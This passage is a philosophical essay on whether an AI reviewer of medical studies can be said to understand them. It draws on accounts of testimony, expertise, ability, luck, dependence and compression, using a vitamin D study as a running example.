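A language model is itself a recipient of testimony, since it learned mostly from text that people wrote. For Quattrociocchi and colleagues, this puts it in roughly the position of Goldman's blindfolded man, because people start from perception and social experience, while a model has to reconstruct meaning from symbols. They also consider newer models' access to images and sound derivative. If they are right, everything the reviewer says about medicine may be hearsay.

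Much human expertise would also be hearsay by the same standard. A statistician learns about causal inference mainly from books and lectures, and a referee for the vitamin D study has only the manuscript, which the AI reviewer reads too. The AI reviewer is at a disadvantage where the relevant knowledge is seldom written down, such as a doctor's sense of which patients colleagues actually prescribe a drug to.

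Readers can also gain very different kinds of knowledge from text. Boyd discusses Jennifer Lackey's notion of isolated second-hand knowledge. For example, if you know nothing about Frida Kahlo and someone tells you that she died in 1954, your belief rests almost entirely on that person's word. A Kahlo enthusiast who hears that a lost painting has turned up can connect the news with everything else they know about her. A model trained on thousands of discussions of observational studies has a lot of related information that a new fact could connect with, but only evidence about the model can show whether it uses those connections when it judges a study.

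Whether a verdict is second-hand depends on what supports it now, wherever the information first came from. If the reviewer is only repeating a statistician's letter about the vitamin D study, its verdict is second-hand. It can't have copied its verdict on a manuscript submitted yesterday, because nobody has written about that manuscript yet. But it could still be applying a rule it picked up from others, such as "distrust observational studies", without any sense of when the rule fails. The rule would then be second-hand even though the verdict was new.

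### Choosing between experts

Suppose the journal runs two AI reviewers and they disagree about the pregnancy study. Goldman's 2001 paper examines the human version of this problem, in which a layperson must decide which of two supposed experts to believe. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject, larger than most people's, and the skill to use it to answer new questions. The layperson can't test for this directly because they lack the knowledge the test would require. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise, evidence of the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

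A layperson who can follow two experts' arguments may see for themselves which conclusion is better supported, but usually too many of the steps depend on specialist knowledge. Goldman suggests that the layperson can still watch the debate, and that an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves objections unanswered. He is warier of judging experts by how quickly and smoothly they reply, because skilled debaters can do this without any expertise.

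The editor can't learn anything about a language model from how quickly and smoothly it answers, since all language models answer that way. Even Goldman's better sign, having a rebuttal, loses much of its value. A human expert who has no answer will sometimes fall silent or change the subject, but a language model can nearly always produce something that looks like a rebuttal. An editor who stages a debate between the two reviewers will therefore have to judge the quality of the rebuttals, which is what the editor was trying to avoid.

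The number of experts who agree can be misleading if some of them are only repeating others. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no support to his opinion. Suppose an editor thinks a study has a 50% chance of being flawed, and each reviewer correctly identifies 90% of flawed studies and 90% of sound ones. One verdict of "flawed" raises the probability of a flaw to 90%. A second raises it to about 98.8% if the reviewers' errors are independent, but leaves it at 90% if the second reviewer always copies the first.

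Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general. For example, followers who chose their guru after carefully checking his past advice give an outsider some evidence that he is worth hearing. Two copies of one AI model haven't chosen each other for any such reason, so if they agree, the editor learns little more than that the model is consistent.

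Professional appraisals, such as degrees and examination results, need more careful interpretation when the expert is an AI system. A medical statistician's degree shows that examiners were satisfied with a few dozen answers. Employers take it as evidence of much wider ability because people who can give those answers can usually do the rest of the job. Nobody has comparable experience of what else an AI system can do when it passes the same examination, and this may change from one model to the next.

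An editor should ask who built the reviewer and what the builder sells, though an expert's sincerity is a separate question from its competence. A track record would help if one of the two reviewers had done better on studies like this one.

### Deferring to an authority

After choosing a reviewer, the editor must still decide how far to defer to it. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Zagzebski argued for complete deference. If I have good reason to believe that I will do better at reaching the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out myself, then the authority's view should replace my own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Bell describes the AI version of this proposal, in which the system's judgment pre-empts the user's own.

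There is a good argument for this deference, even though it sounds servile. Suppose the reviewer is right about 95% of studies and the editor about 75%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 27.5% of studies, and the reviewer will be right in 86% of those disagreements. An editor who always defers will be right 95% of the time, compared with 85% for one who follows their own opinion in half of the disagreements, with no special insight into which ones to pick.

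Overriding the reviewer improves the editor's decisions only if the editor can identify cases in which the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right. A critique sometimes helps the editor do this, while a verdict alone gives almost no help. If the reviewer objects that the treatment wasn't assigned at random, but the methods section describes random assignment, the editor should ignore the objection however good the reviewer's average is. Pre-emption also assumes that the 95% figure applies to the kind of study under review, and nobody knows whether it does for the pregnancy study.

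Christoph Jäger has criticised Zagzebski's account for leaving out understanding. People often go to an authority to see why something is so, and they won't learn this by setting aside their own reasons and adopting the authority's belief. Someone who has more true beliefs but no understanding can't offer much help. Michel Croce adds that an authority has to be good at recognising and supplying what a particular novice is missing. This emphasis on helping novices has spread to definitions of expertise. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes a view, which Goldman came to support, that being an expert just means having the capacity to help laypeople with their questions.

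A study reviewer that gave one-word verdicts and was nearly always right would be an authority by Zagzebski's standard, but closer to an oracle by Jäger's and Croce's. Zagzebski's standard is the one that matters for deciding whether to accept or reject a study. Jäger's and Croce's becomes important when researchers have to repair their study, or when the editor needs to notice that the reviewer has made a mistake.

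Helping people understand a subject doesn't show that a reviewer understands it. A good textbook helps thousands of students understand confounding, the technical name for the problem with the vitamin D study, without understanding anything itself. Unlike a textbook, a reviewer can find out what a confused editor is missing and explain that point, even about a study no textbook mentions. That is better evidence of understanding, but it is evidence about how the reviewer handles questions, which an examiner could test without a confused editor.

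### Accepting a theorem without understanding it

In their daily work, mathematicians now face the gap between accepting a result and understanding it. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, September 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that language models can solve major open problems in many fields, but argue that solving problems was only ever "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. After a human breakthrough, mathematicians would spend years on talks, discussions and simplifications, until a student could learn the result from a textbook. The signatories fear that AI companies will produce answers too fast for this to happen.

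A mathematician can share this concern without doubting an AI system's theorem. They may have excellent grounds for accepting it, particularly if a proof checker has verified every step, and still have no idea why it is true. M. Levent Doğan, one of the two respondents in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), found the declaration unsatisfying but agreed that every mathematician has experienced this difference between accepting a theorem and understanding it. The other respondent, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, pointed out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and called understanding in some sense a luxury. That attitude is reasonable for someone who only wants to build on a theorem, but someone who wants to know whether the same idea will work on a neighbouring problem needs to understand why the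 theorem is true.

The mathematical case also shows that following a critique may not be enough to understand it. Unlike a bare verdict, a proof contains every reason for its conclusion, but a reader can check it line by line and still not see why the theorem holds. That is why mathematicians worked on the talks and simplifications. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have received it for new proofs. Similarly, an editor could verify each sentence of a long statistical critique and be no better able to judge the next study.

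Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, objects in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that mathematicians differ over whether understanding is the goal or a means to solving problems. But he also recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He got nowhere, but he spent happy hours taking the differences between successive cubes and other powers, and discovered a pattern in them. When he was later taught about such sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise. Zagzebski could say that he had done the grasping himself, and Boyd could say that he already knew something that his teachers' testimony could fit into.

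## Understanding why as a set of abilities

Perhaps Gowers got more from his teacher's lesson because he could already do something with what he heard. According to the ability account, understanding is being able to do certain things with an explanation. This account should appeal to an editor who wants to test an AI reviewer, because it is easier to set tasks that test an ability than tasks that test an inner act of grasping. Hills gave the best-known version of the account.

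### Hills's list

Hills introduced her list of abilities in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), which concerned ethics, and later applied it to understanding why in general. Morita (2024) quotes the later version in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*. Someone who understands why a fact *p* is true believes that *p* and that *q* is the reason for it, and can do six things in the right sort of circumstances. Hills calls having these abilities "cognitive control".

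For the study reviewer, *p* could be that the vitamin D study doesn't show the pills prevent heart attacks. The reason, *q*, is that the people who took the pills probably smoked less and exercised more than the others, and the investigators measured neither. Hills also uses a similar fact, *p\**, with a similar reason, *q\**. Suppose a second study assigned the pills at random, but many people in the pill group dropped out when they began to feel unwell, and the investigators counted heart attacks only among those who stayed. This study doesn't show the pills work either (*p\**), because the two groups no longer matched when the investigators compared them (*q\**).

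The six abilities, applied to the reviewer, are these:

1. Follow someone else's explanation of why *p*. The editor shows the reviewer a statistician's letter about the vitamin D study, and the reviewer can point to the step that the argument couldn't do without.
2. Explain why *p* in its own words. The reviewer can write its critique for someone who has never heard of confounding, without borrowing the letter's phrases.
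3. Conclude that *p*, or probably *p*, from *q*. From a description of who took the pills and what the investigators measured, the reviewer can work out that the heart attack figures won't settle the question.
4. Conclude that *p\**, or probably *p\**, from *q\**. From a description of who left the second study, the reviewer can work out that random assignment didn't save the result.
5. Supply *q* when given *p*. The editor says only that the vitamin D study fails, and the reviewer blames smoking and exercise rather than the sample size.
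6. Supply *q\** when given *p\**. The editor says only that the second study fails, and the reviewer finds the dropouts instead of complaining again that people chose their own pills.

A reviewer that had memorised the letter could do most of the things on the list for the vitamin D study, because the letter contains both the reason and the conclusion, and a language model can rephrase almost anything. Memorising the letter would not help with the second study, which requires transfer, the ability to apply the same reason correctly to a new kind of case. In both studies, the reason is that the groups differed in something besides the pills.

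Hills says only that the new case should be similar without being identical, so a lot depends on which case the examiner chooses. A study of vitamin C pills with the same design would hardly test anything, while a reviewer could fail on a study of school funding and still understand medical studies well.

Someone with these abilities can still fail when the circumstances are not of the right sort. A statistician with a fever might overlook the dropouts, and a model might overlook them because software garbled a table. The examiner should decide beforehand which circumstances are fair, or the reviewer's makers will be able to explain away every failure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hills also accepts that people have these abilities to different degrees and that some cases may require further abilities.

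Hills's account also requires belief. If AI systems have no beliefs, then no AI reviewer understands anything by her definition, however well it does on all six tasks. An editor can ignore this requirement, because the reviewer's answers would be just as useful whether or not it has beliefs.

### Knowing why without the abilities

Hills thinks a person can know why something is so without having any of this control over the explanation. Morita gives an example from chemistry. Alice reads in a textbook that an ammonia molecule is shaped like a pyramid, and that this shape makes it polar, meaning one end has a slight negative charge and the other a slight positive one. She has good reason to trust the book, so she knows why ammonia is polar. But when she reads that a water molecule is bent, she may have no idea whether water is polar too, whereas someone who understood why ammonia is polar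 could work it out.

If a teacher tells Alice that water is polar because its molecule is bent, she will get water right but not know what to say about carbon dioxide, whose molecule is straight. Hills argues that a person could keep collecting facts like these and still lack the good judgment to form new true beliefs about related cases.

Emily Sullivan objects that ordinary knowledge takes ability too. A detective who is good at telling trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones might use that ability to learn that a client's wife is having an affair. Morita replies that the detective needed this ability before he could know about the affair, whereas someone who comes to understand a thing gains an ability by doing so. Alice, for example, used her judgment of textbooks to learn about ammonia, but learning this did not make her better at chemistry.

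Xingming Hu raises a similar objection with what-if questions, which ask how a result would change if some condition were different. Suppose a child says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but can't say what would have happened if she hadn't. She doesn't seem even to know why the car is moving, so knowledge also requires the ability to answer what-if questions. Morita agrees about the child but thinks the question tests only whether she has the concept of a cause. Anyone who grasps what "because" means can say that the car would have stayed still without the push.

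This matters for examining an AI reviewer, because many obvious what-if questions are as easy as the one about the toy car. If the reviewer has just criticised the investigators for not measuring smoking, it can answer "What if they had measured it?" by rephrasing its criticism. It would have to do more work to say what follows if the investigators had studied only people who had never smoked (exercise could still explain the result), or if people who take supplements smoked *more* than others (smoking couldn't then explain why they had fewer heart attacks).

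### Sliwa's objection

Sliwa thinks that understanding why something is wrong is the same as knowing why it is wrong, and that people who understand more just know more. A first-year student and an ethics lecturer may both know that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. The lecturer can also rule out many other accounts of what is wrong with it and say how it differs from infringing copyright. Similarly, in medicine, a statistician would know many more ways a study can go wrong than an editor who had only heard about smoking.

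Sliwa's view makes it easy to see why understanding comes in degrees. It is less clear how much knowledge is enough for understanding, or what Sliwa should say about a student who memorises a long list of rejected explanations without seeing why any of them fails.

Sliwa also objects to the list itself. She defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills concentrates on explanations and inferences and so can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. A nurse who has spent years with dying patients may know at once that a remark was cruel but be unable to say why. The two may partly be talking about different things, since Sliwa separates the general capacity for moral understanding from understanding why a particular act is wrong, and Hills's list describes only the second.

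If Sliwa's definition carries over from ethics to statistics, a reviewer that recognised bad studies on sight would deserve credit for understanding even if it couldn't explain its judgments. Some experienced referees are like this, and a journal would be glad to have one. But the editor has a practical reason to side with Hills, because an expert who can't explain their judgments looks the same from the outside as a program that relies on a cue. The editor would have only the track record to judge by.

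A reviewer may also see the right considerations and still reach the wrong verdict. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, describes Anna, a journalist bound for a dangerous region, who has to decide whether to tell her family where she is going. She weighs the wrongness of lying against the sleepless nights the truth would cause her parents. She decides to lie, and Dishaw stipulates that this is a mistake. Anna can't understand why lying is the right thing to do, because it isn't, but she obviously understands a good deal about her situation. A reviewer could likewise find every real strength and weakness of the pregnancy study and then misjudge the balance between them. If the journal scored only verdicts, this reviewer would score no better than one that had noticed none of them.

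Dishaw's other example is a hedge fund manager who can explain exactly why it would be wrong to raise the price of a vital medicine, but doesn't treat this as a reason not to do it. None of Hills's six abilities covers the step from an explanation to what someone should do about it. An examiner would have to check separately that a reviewer who explains a fatal flaw well doesn't still recommend publication.

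### The right explanation by accident

If understanding is a kind of knowledge, whatever rules out knowledge should rule out understanding too. Most epistemologists think that certain kinds of luck rule out knowledge. For example, someone who glances at a stopped watch just when it shows the right time has a true and reasonable belief, but doesn't know what time it is.

Kvanvig argued that understanding is compatible with this sort of luck. He imagines someone who reads a history of the Comanche and learns why they dominated the southern plains of North America from the late seventeenth century to the late nineteenth. Everything in the book is true, and the reader can answer any question about the subject. But most books on the Comanche are full of mistakes, and the reader could easily have picked up one of those. Kvanvig thinks the reader therefore lacks knowledge but still understands,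 because understanding requires only that the beliefs be true and that the reader see how they explain one another.

Pritchard thinks the answer depends on the source of the luck. In one version of the story, the book is a collection of rumours that happen to be true, and he denies that its reader understands anything about the Comanche. In another version, the book is carefully researched but sits on a shelf of bad books. Pritchard says this reader understands, although he agrees with Kvanvig that the reader doesn't know.

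In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) replies that in all these cases the reader has either both knowledge and understanding or neither. If the book's author drew conclusions from a single example, without considering other causes, then the author doesn't understand Comanche dominance, and it is hard to see how a reader could come to understand it from the book. If the book is good and only the books around it are bad, Grimm is willing to say that the reader has both. He borrows a case from John Hawthorne in which six children look up the capital of Austria in six different books, only one of which is right. Most people say that the child who read "Vienna" knows the answer.

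In Grimm's example, a blacksmith likes to put chestnuts on a red-hot anvil and swing his hammer so that it grazes each one just as the heat makes it explode. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer itself shatters the chestnut. Becky walks in just then and concludes that the blow broke it. She is right, but she would have concluded the same on any day when the heat was responsible. Grimm denies that she understands why the chestnut shattered.

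Suppose the reviewer got its correct explanation of the vitamin D study from a letter in its training text. If a careful statistician wrote the letter, and most other letters about the study were confused, Kvanvig and Pritchard would say that the reviewer can understand the problem, and Grimm would probably agree. If the writer was guessing, Pritchard and Grimm would deny this, but Kvanvig, as Grimm reads him, would not. In practice, a language model's training text mixes good and bad sources. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Yasha Rohwer's argument that people can build understanding from such a mixture, even when luck played a part in some of it.

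These arguments rely heavily on intuitions about each case, and philosophers' intuitions differ. In *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo gave 154 adults versions of the chestnut story. Some participants rated whether Becky *knows* why the chestnut exploded, and others rated whether she *understands* why. When Becky was lucky in the way Grimm describes, ratings were not significantly lower than when no luck was involved. When she was hallucinating a scene that happened to match what was in front of her, ratings fell to around the middle of the scale. The ratings for knowing and understanding did not differ significantly in any version.

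So most people agree with Grimm about whether the two go together but disagree with him about whether Becky understands. These results describe how people use the words, and an editor can't use them to decide which reviewers to rely on.

For that purpose, it matters whether the reviewer would need to be lucky again. In a thought experiment by Richard Foley, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble a man with an enormous stock of true beliefs. He needs no further luck to answer the next question well, whereas Becky needs fresh luck with every chestnut. If a company trained a reviewer on unusually good text by pure chance, the journal could rely on it as it could on Foley's man. A reviewer that attributes every surprising result about supplements to smoking is in Becky's position. Its critique of the vitamin D study would be true and well written, and the editor could discover the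 flaw only by trying the reviewer on a study that had properly accounted for smoking.

### Telling a right explanation from a wrong one

Khalifa (2013), in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, argues that understanding why something happened requires a reliable ability to evaluate explanations. A person with this ability considers several possible explanations, works out what evidence to expect if each were true, and rejects those that don't fit the evidence. The ability is reliable if the resulting belief couldn't easily have been false.

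The examiner calls this skill discrimination, which means telling the right explanation from a plausible wrong one. It isn't on Hills's list, where the reviewer only has to follow and give correct explanations. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) includes something similar in its account of how people understand science, which covers the ability to explain claims, challenge them, and reject them when necessary.

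Khalifa imagines two people whose house has burned down, with partygoers in firefighter costumes mixed in among the real firefighters. Tommy can tell which firefighters are real, but he would believe any explanation they gave him. Mira can't tell who is in costume, but she can recognise a bad explanation of the fire whoever offers it. Khalifa thinks that Mira clearly understands why the house burned down, and that it is at least doubtful whether Tommy does. A reviewer that had learned which research groups to trust would be like Tommy, and would approve a flawed study if it came from one of those groups.

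In another of Khalifa's cases, Fiona, a firefighter, examines the embers carefully and correctly concludes that a faulty breaker box started the fire. But a grounding wire shorted at the same moment, and if the wire had started the fire, she would have found the same evidence and still blamed the breaker box. Her colleague Keisha says that either the breaker box or the wire was the cause. Khalifa considers Keisha the more reliable judge of explanations, although only Fiona names the true cause.

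Fiona makes the same mistake as the vitamin D investigators, because she hasn't ruled out another explanation that could easily have been true. An AI reviewer could make it too, and a poorly designed marking scheme would reward it. Suppose the evidence fits two flaws equally well and each is the real one half the time. If the scheme gives credit only for naming the real flaw, a reviewer that always names the same flaw will score 50%, while one that says the evidence can't distinguish between them will score zero. "Nobody can tell from these data" may be the best verdict available for the pregnancy study, so the test has to give credit for it.

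One objection is that Khalifa sets the standard too high, since most people can rule out only a few rivals to anything they believe. He answers that how many someone must rule out depends on the context, so a student needs to rule out fewer than a scientist. He is also describing exemplary understanding, as found in well-established science, and he allows that people who fall short of it may have a more modest kind. It seems fair to hold a reviewer to the higher standard if it is doing a specialist's job.

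### Seeing consequences without calculating them

De Regt's account is about skill in using theories. He and Dennis Dieks proposed two criteria, which *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) applies to AI. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it that is intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who understands the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

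Intelligibility depends on the people using a theory as well as the theory itself, so the same equations may be intelligible to a physicist but not to a student. It also depends on their tools. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a good data display can make a model easier to reason about, even if the display explains nothing by itself.

The vitamin D study gives a simple case of seeing a consequence before calculating it. Suppose the pills do nothing, and half of the 40,000 people take them. One in ten of those who take them smokes, and three in ten of the rest do. Over ten years, 6% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have a heart attack. The people who take the pills will then have 480 heart attacks and the others will have 640, so the useless pills will seem to prevent a quarter of heart attacks.

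Before it sees any of these figures, a reviewer that understands confounding should be able to say that the pills will look better than they are. It should also be able to say that useless pills would look harmful if smokers were the ones who liked them. For the pregnancy study, it should see that a drug will tend to look worse than it is if doctors give it mainly to women who are already seriously ill.

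Reaching a conclusion without exact calculation is a sensible test of understanding for people, who calculate slowly. The test is less obviously right for an AI reviewer with statistical software, because the reviewer could run a thousand simulations to find the direction of the error. An editor shouldn't object to that, but the reviewer would still have to know what to simulate. A rough expectation of the result would also help it notice if a mistake in its code had reversed the direction.

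De Regt has also helped turn the account into a plan for testing, in *Towards a benchmark for scientific understanding in humans and machines* (Barman, Caron, Claassen and de Regt, 2024). The paper treats understanding as the ability to perform certain tasks, and proposes asking people and AI systems the same kinds of question. To answer them, a person or system must give relevant information, combine it into an explanation, or say how things would be different in other circumstances. An examiner could ask the reviewer what the investigators measured, why their result doesn't support their conclusion, and what would change if people who take supplements smoked more than others.

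Using the same test for people and machines prevents anyone from demanding more of a machine without saying so. But, as with professional examinations, a good answer may be weaker evidence of understanding in a language model than in a person, because the model may have been trained on every published discussion of a well-known study.

### A large enough store of answers

People who can multiply can multiply numbers nobody will ever ask them about. Any ability covers more cases than an examiner could try, so the examiner has to infer it from a limited number of answers. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) shows how badly mistaken this inference can be.

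Block imagined a machine that converses by typing. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of up to an hour and kept those in which the machine's side makes sense. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the person replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would talk sensibly about anything for an hour just by looking up its lines. Block concluded that any intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers, and that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers as well as on what they are.

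The machine could pass every test in this section. It could explain the vitamin D study in new words, find the dropouts, reject bad explanations and answer what-if questions, provided the programmers had thought of them. Someone who holds that understanding is only a set of abilities must either say that the machine understands or add a condition about how it produces its answers.

Nobody could build a system that stores an answer for every possible study, as Block knew. Even if an examiner described each study by only a hundred yes-or-no facts, there would be more than 10³⁰ possible studies. A real system that does well on studies drawn at random from so many must be using something much shorter than a list of answers, but it need not understand causal inference. The label reviewer, for example, needed only one short rule to score 95% in the journal's test.

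A complete store of answers wouldn't be a problem for an editor, because it would include the right verdict on the pregnancy study. The danger is a partial store, or a short rule, that covers the test but not the pregnancy study. Questions written after the model's training would rule out memorised answers, but a cue the model learned from older questions may work just as well on the new ones if the same experts write them in the same style. The examiner has to know what the right answer depends on to choose questions that have the cue or the flaw but not both.

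## Understanding as a grasp of what depends on what

According to the dependence account, a reviewer that understands a study knows what the right verdict depends on, as the examiner must. Its understanding consists in representing what depends on what, and the abilities on Hills's list follow from that. Unlike the ability account, this gives the editor a reason to expect the reviewer to get unfamiliar studies right.

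### Two ways of knowing a cause

The oldest version of the view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, is that understanding why something happened means knowing its cause. Pritchard's burned-house case looks like a counterexample, since a boy knows that faulty wiring caused the fire but doesn't understand why the house burned down. Grimm replies in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* that a person can know a cause in two ways. They can accept on good authority that one thing caused another, or they can grasp how a change in the cause would or wouldn't change the effect.

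Grimm compares this with arithmetic. Someone who accepts a calculator's answer that 207 + 86 = 293 knows something that must be true, but doesn't see that it must be. It wouldn't help if the calculator also displayed "and this is necessarily so", because that would only be one more statement to accept.

So if the boy can only repeat what his father told him, he doesn't understand the fire. If he sees that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound, Grimm credits him with some understanding, though an electrician has more. A cook whose eyes water knows that the onions are the cause and the time of day isn't. A chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible can also predict which other vegetables would have the same effect. Grimm thinks we should credit the cook with understanding too. If we denied it to the cook because the chemist has a deeper explanation, we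 would have to deny it to the chemist as well, since a physicist has a still deeper one.

What-if questions, which came up earlier as a test of ability, belong to this concept of understanding. James Woodward, who made them central to the theory of explanation, thinks that "seeing" or "grasping" a connection ultimately means being able to answer them. Grimm later compared what a person grasps to a map of variables joined by arrows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this map as "mobile" because someone who has it can give one variable a new value and work out which others would change.

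A map of the vitamin D study would have one arrow from healthy habits to taking the pills and another from healthy habits to fewer heart attacks. The investigators claim a third arrow, from the pills to fewer heart attacks. Random assignment would have removed the first arrow, so a large difference between the groups would have been evidence for the third. A reviewer with this map can see why the study fails and how random assignment would have fixed it.

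"Cause" is too narrow a word for some of these relations. Socrates' death made his wife Xanthippe a widow without physically acting on her. Grimm is willing to speak of dependence instead, with causation as one kind. The reviewer needs this broader notion because the vitamin D study's conclusion lacks support in virtue of the study's design, which is not a causal relation.

### Dependence without an explanation

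In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén extends the idea from single events to whole phenomena. On his account, someone understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the network of dependence relations around it. The more accurate and comprehensive the model, the better they understand the phenomenon. How accurate and comprehensive it must be depends on context, so a student and a professor can both understand Brownian motion by different standards.

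Dellsén's models also include what does *not* depend on what. He therefore disagrees with Strevens (2013), who holds in *No Understanding without Explanation* that to understand why a phenomenon occurs is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Suppose an electron is equally likely to go left or right, nothing settles which, and it goes left. Dellsén argues that someone who knows nothing settles it understands the system better than someone still looking for a hidden cause, even though nothing explains why the electron went left. Defenders of Strevens's view can answer that the probabilities explain the outcome, or deny that anyone understands it. Dellsén admits that his cases don't refute them.

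Critics of medical studies often need to recognize that a finding lacks the kind of explanation the investigators want. Suppose vitamin D pills are useless and show no benefit overall, and the investigators then look at 20 separate groups of participants. If each comparison has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will seem to benefit. If that group is left-handed men, a reviewer that looks for a biological reason why vitamin D helps them has failed to recognize that the apparent benefit is due to chance.

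All these accounts rely on the word "grasp". Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, proposes that a person grasps a property roughly to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. A reviewer that grasps confounding, for example, could find it in a paper that never uses the word. Recognising instances is an ability, so the dependence account still has to appeal to abilities.

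### Unification and compression

On another family of accounts, we understand the world by needing fewer separate facts to describe it. In 1974 Michael Friedman argued that scientific understanding grows as we reduce the number of independent assumptions we have to accept. Philip Kitcher developed the idea in terms of patterns of argument that scientists can reuse. Chen and colleagues describe a view, rooted in Kitcher's work, that Newton's laws of motion give a deeper model than Kepler's laws of planetary motion because Kepler's can be derived from Newton's.

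Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* keeps the central idea but drops the requirement that everything take the form of an argument. On this view, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. Wilkenfeld remembers a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. A logician remembers the main idea and a few rules, and rebuilds the rest.

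Wilkenfeld also ties compression to what human minds can use. Logicians can replace "and", "or" and "not" with a single symbol, which is more unified but makes proofs harder for people to follow. Restricting compression to what humans can use makes sense for people, but it leaves open which kinds of compression would count for a machine with a very different memory.

Unlike tracking causes, compression works in either direction. Wilkenfeld couldn't recall who had killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, but he knew that the assassination started the First World War, and inferred from this that the killers were foreigners and the victim important. He counts that as understanding the assassination through its effects. At a given hour, you can likewise calculate a tower's height from the length of its shadow, or the shadow's length from the tower's height. But building the tower higher would lengthen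 the shadow, while waiting until evening for a longer shadow wouldn't change the tower's height. To know what would happen if something changed, you need to know which thing depends on the other.

A worse problem with using compression to choose a reviewer is that it can favor the label reviewer over the flaw reviewer. Minimum description length, a common measure of compression, adds the length of a rule to the length of the extra information needed to recover the data from it. On the 1,000 test papers, the label reviewer was right 95% of the time and the flaw reviewer 90%. If half the papers are flawed, listing the right verdicts one by one takes about 1,000 bits. The label reviewer's rule, "flag observational studies", leaves 50 exceptions, which take about 282 bits to record. The flaw reviewer's 100 exceptions take about 464 bits. The label reviewer's rule is also shorter to state, so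 its total description length is smaller.

Wilkenfeld faces a similar difficulty with fitting curves to data. Compression usually guards against overfitting, which means fitting the random noise in the data along with the real pattern. But a very wiggly curve can be a more compact record of 22 data points than a simple curve plus the error at each point. Wilkenfeld concedes that the wiggly curve then gives more understanding, but only of those points. The simple curve gives a better sense of the wider world, which is what an editor judging a new study always cares about.

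### A table and a formula

Chen and colleagues illustrate the dependence account with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured falls and answers 83% of test questions correctly. EQUATION calculates *d* = 0.5*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *t* the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. It answers only 76% correctly, because the formula leaves out air resistance, which affected the measured falls.

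A scientist who thinks that test performance constitutes understanding will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. One who treats performance as indirect evidence can instead favor EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time, whereas LOOK-UP only lists times and their distances.

The difference shows up when a question is about a time missing from the table. If the table has entries for 2 and 3 seconds but none for 2.5, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres for 2.5 seconds and LOOK-UP can't give an answer. If one later question in ten concerned a missing time and nothing else changed, LOOK-UP's score would drop to about 75%, just below EQUATION's.

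A system could also estimate values missing from the table by drawing a straight line between neighbouring entries. Ignoring air resistance, a dropped object falls 19.6 metres in 2 seconds and 44.1 metres in 3 seconds, so the line gives 31.9 metres at 2.5 seconds, which is only 4% too far. But if the table stopped at 3 seconds and the system extended the same line to 6 seconds, it would predict 117.6 metres instead of 176.4. A system can therefore be good at interpolation, which fills gaps between known cases, but hopeless at extrapolation, which goes beyond them.

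The formula also has limits. For a fall of ten seconds it gives 490 metres, but a skydiver covers only about 300, because air resistance grows with speed. A table with a measurement for ten seconds would be much more accurate. EQUATION correctly represents the dependence on gravity but leaves out the dependence on air resistance, which doesn't matter for a short drop. The formula doesn't indicate when air resistance will start to matter.

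Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, raise a related objection to Dellsén's account. They point out that scientific understanding often involves knowing the limits of one's models, and they propose adding this to the account. A physicist who applies the formula to a dropped stone but not to a skydiver has this knowledge, which EQUATION lacks. A reviewer would need the same kind of knowledge to say that its methods don't settle the pregnancy study.

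### Freeborn's definition

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers a definition designed to fit machines as well as people. In short, a system understands something if it has an adequate internal model of it, stable links between the model and its target, and reliable predictions that come from the model. In full, a system *S* understands a property *p* of a target *T* insofar as it meets four conditions:

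1. Part of *S* works as an adequate model, *M*, of some aspect of *T*.
2. *M* systematically tracks *p* without memorising it.
3. Suitable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the terms of *M* to those of *T*.
4. *S* can use *M* to work out, at least approximately, facts about *p*.

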